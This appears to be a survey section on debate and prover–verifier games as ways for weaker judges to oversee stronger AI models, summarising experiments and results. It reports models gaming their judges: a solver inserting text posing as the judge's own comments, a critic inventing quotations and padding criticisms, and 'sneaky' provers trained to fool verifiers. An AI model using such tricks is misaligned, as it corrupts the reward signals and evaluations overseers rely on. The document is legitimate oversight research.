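The first test of debate used the handwritten digits that also served as test data for early GANs. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. Then they fixed the judge and had two debaters, who could see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters weren't trained networks. A search program chose each pixel after 10,000 simulated continuations. The table shows how often the judge was right, in percent:

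| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

In the last column, the honest debater succeeded on an image only if it beat all nine possible lies, so the improvement isn't just the result of narrowing ten options to two. Having to commit to one lie in advance made lying much harder. But debaters could not misreport a pixel, whereas almost any statement in an ordinary argument can be false.

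Early experiments in natural language mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate between people did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues got good results with language models as debaters in 2024. That year, a team at Google DeepMind removed the hidden text and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may have come from the debaters quoting useful passages.

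In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five experiments. In the main one, people chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate group started somewhat below chance and ended somewhat above it, and had more room to improve than the single-adviser group. In another experiment, weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

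Language models did not benefit consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when a model judge can benefit. They had one model solve programming or logic problems and another copy of it act as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which combines how well it recognises correct and incorrect solutions:

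| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither was true of the last two pairs, where the small changes could be due to chance. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a critic that is no better than the judge has little to add. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

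Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training with a critic

These experiments mostly tested debate with models that were already trained, while the original proposal was to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way, using a weaker judge that stayed fixed. The model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of yes votes, and Bob's is the share of no votes. Kenton and colleagues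 knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained such text, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Bob raised the peak only slightly, but the stability would be valuable on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

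The scheme protects a frozen judge by continuing to train the critic, Bob, who has to learn to point out whatever Alice does to mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used critics that didn't learn, the results were no better than without a critic.

But Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words prevented this, though it also restricts honest explanations of subtle errors. Using one network for both roles evidently doesn't guarantee a balanced game, because one role may be easier to win. When the judge was weaker, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply to him helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched debaters from different stages of training. They had reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value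 to keep training stable.

In a similar experiment on easier mathematics, Wells and colleagues (2026) also got more accurate solutions, but their critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues now think players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

### Learning to check a proof

Prover–verifier games train the judge too. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, based them on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. In the game, the verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that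 answer is wrong.

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose half of the claims are true and the prover commits first. If its messages reveal which claims are true, the verifier learns to reject all the false ones. The prover's loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the verifier accepts, so it becomes infinite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier accepts with probability one half and the loss is $\log 2$. This is the lowest loss the prover can achieve, so it does best by sending useless messages.

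If the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the particular claims, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, a complete and sound verifier is still part of an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

A verifier that can check proofs can prepare for all provers at once, because a false proof is false no matter which prover wrote it. Committing first can therefore help a verifier, though it doesn't help a GAN's discriminator.

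Anil and colleagues tested this on small pictures that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of the picture, and the prover indicated where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover, which never fooled it. Optimising the messages directly rarely fooled it. The frozen discriminators in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment lacked this resistance. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

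### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. The prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computation in its initial training as the verifier. Each round went as follows:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
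2. Instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a high reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for an incorrect one.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both networks to their original parameters and start the next round.

Only the collected solutions carry over from one round to the next, so the verifier trains against past provers as well as the latest one, much like the classifier in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

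The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. After the first round, Kirchner and colleagues could not fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size in separate attacks of 8,000 training steps each. Verifiers a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable. Verifiers of equal size did not become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. In RAL, by contrast, the largest judges worked best.

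A verifier can also learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors. To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small discriminator to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. The discriminator was almost perfect at the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. When they used a different reward, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish and the verifier improved less consistently.

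They then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training the prover only for correct answers had made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. However, training with the game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

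This loss is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite those solutions so that they are easy to check.

People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot. This evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

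### How the games differ from a GAN

| | GAN | Debate | Prover–verifier game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where truth enters | The program knows which images are real | The judge has to recognise it from the arguments | Known answers show which solutions are correct |
| Does the judge learn during the contest? | Yes | Not in the digit experiment or in Kenton and colleagues' training | Yes |
| Ideal equilibrium | The generator matches the data, and the discriminator can't tell them apart | Both debaters are honest, if lies are harder to tell than to refute | The verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones |

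A successful verifier is still useful after training, because its labels record whether a solution is correct, not who wrote it. But success is hard to guarantee in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. Kirchner and colleagues could test their verifier only against particular attacks, so a different attack might still succeed.

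Debate needs no answer key, which makes it more relevant to work that nobody can grade. But if the judge systematically prefers a false argument, both debaters learn to use it, and nothing else in the game corrects the error. A prover–verifier game can correct it only on problems whose answers are already known. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions will also do so on other kinds of problems, but they trained and tested their models only on school mathematics.
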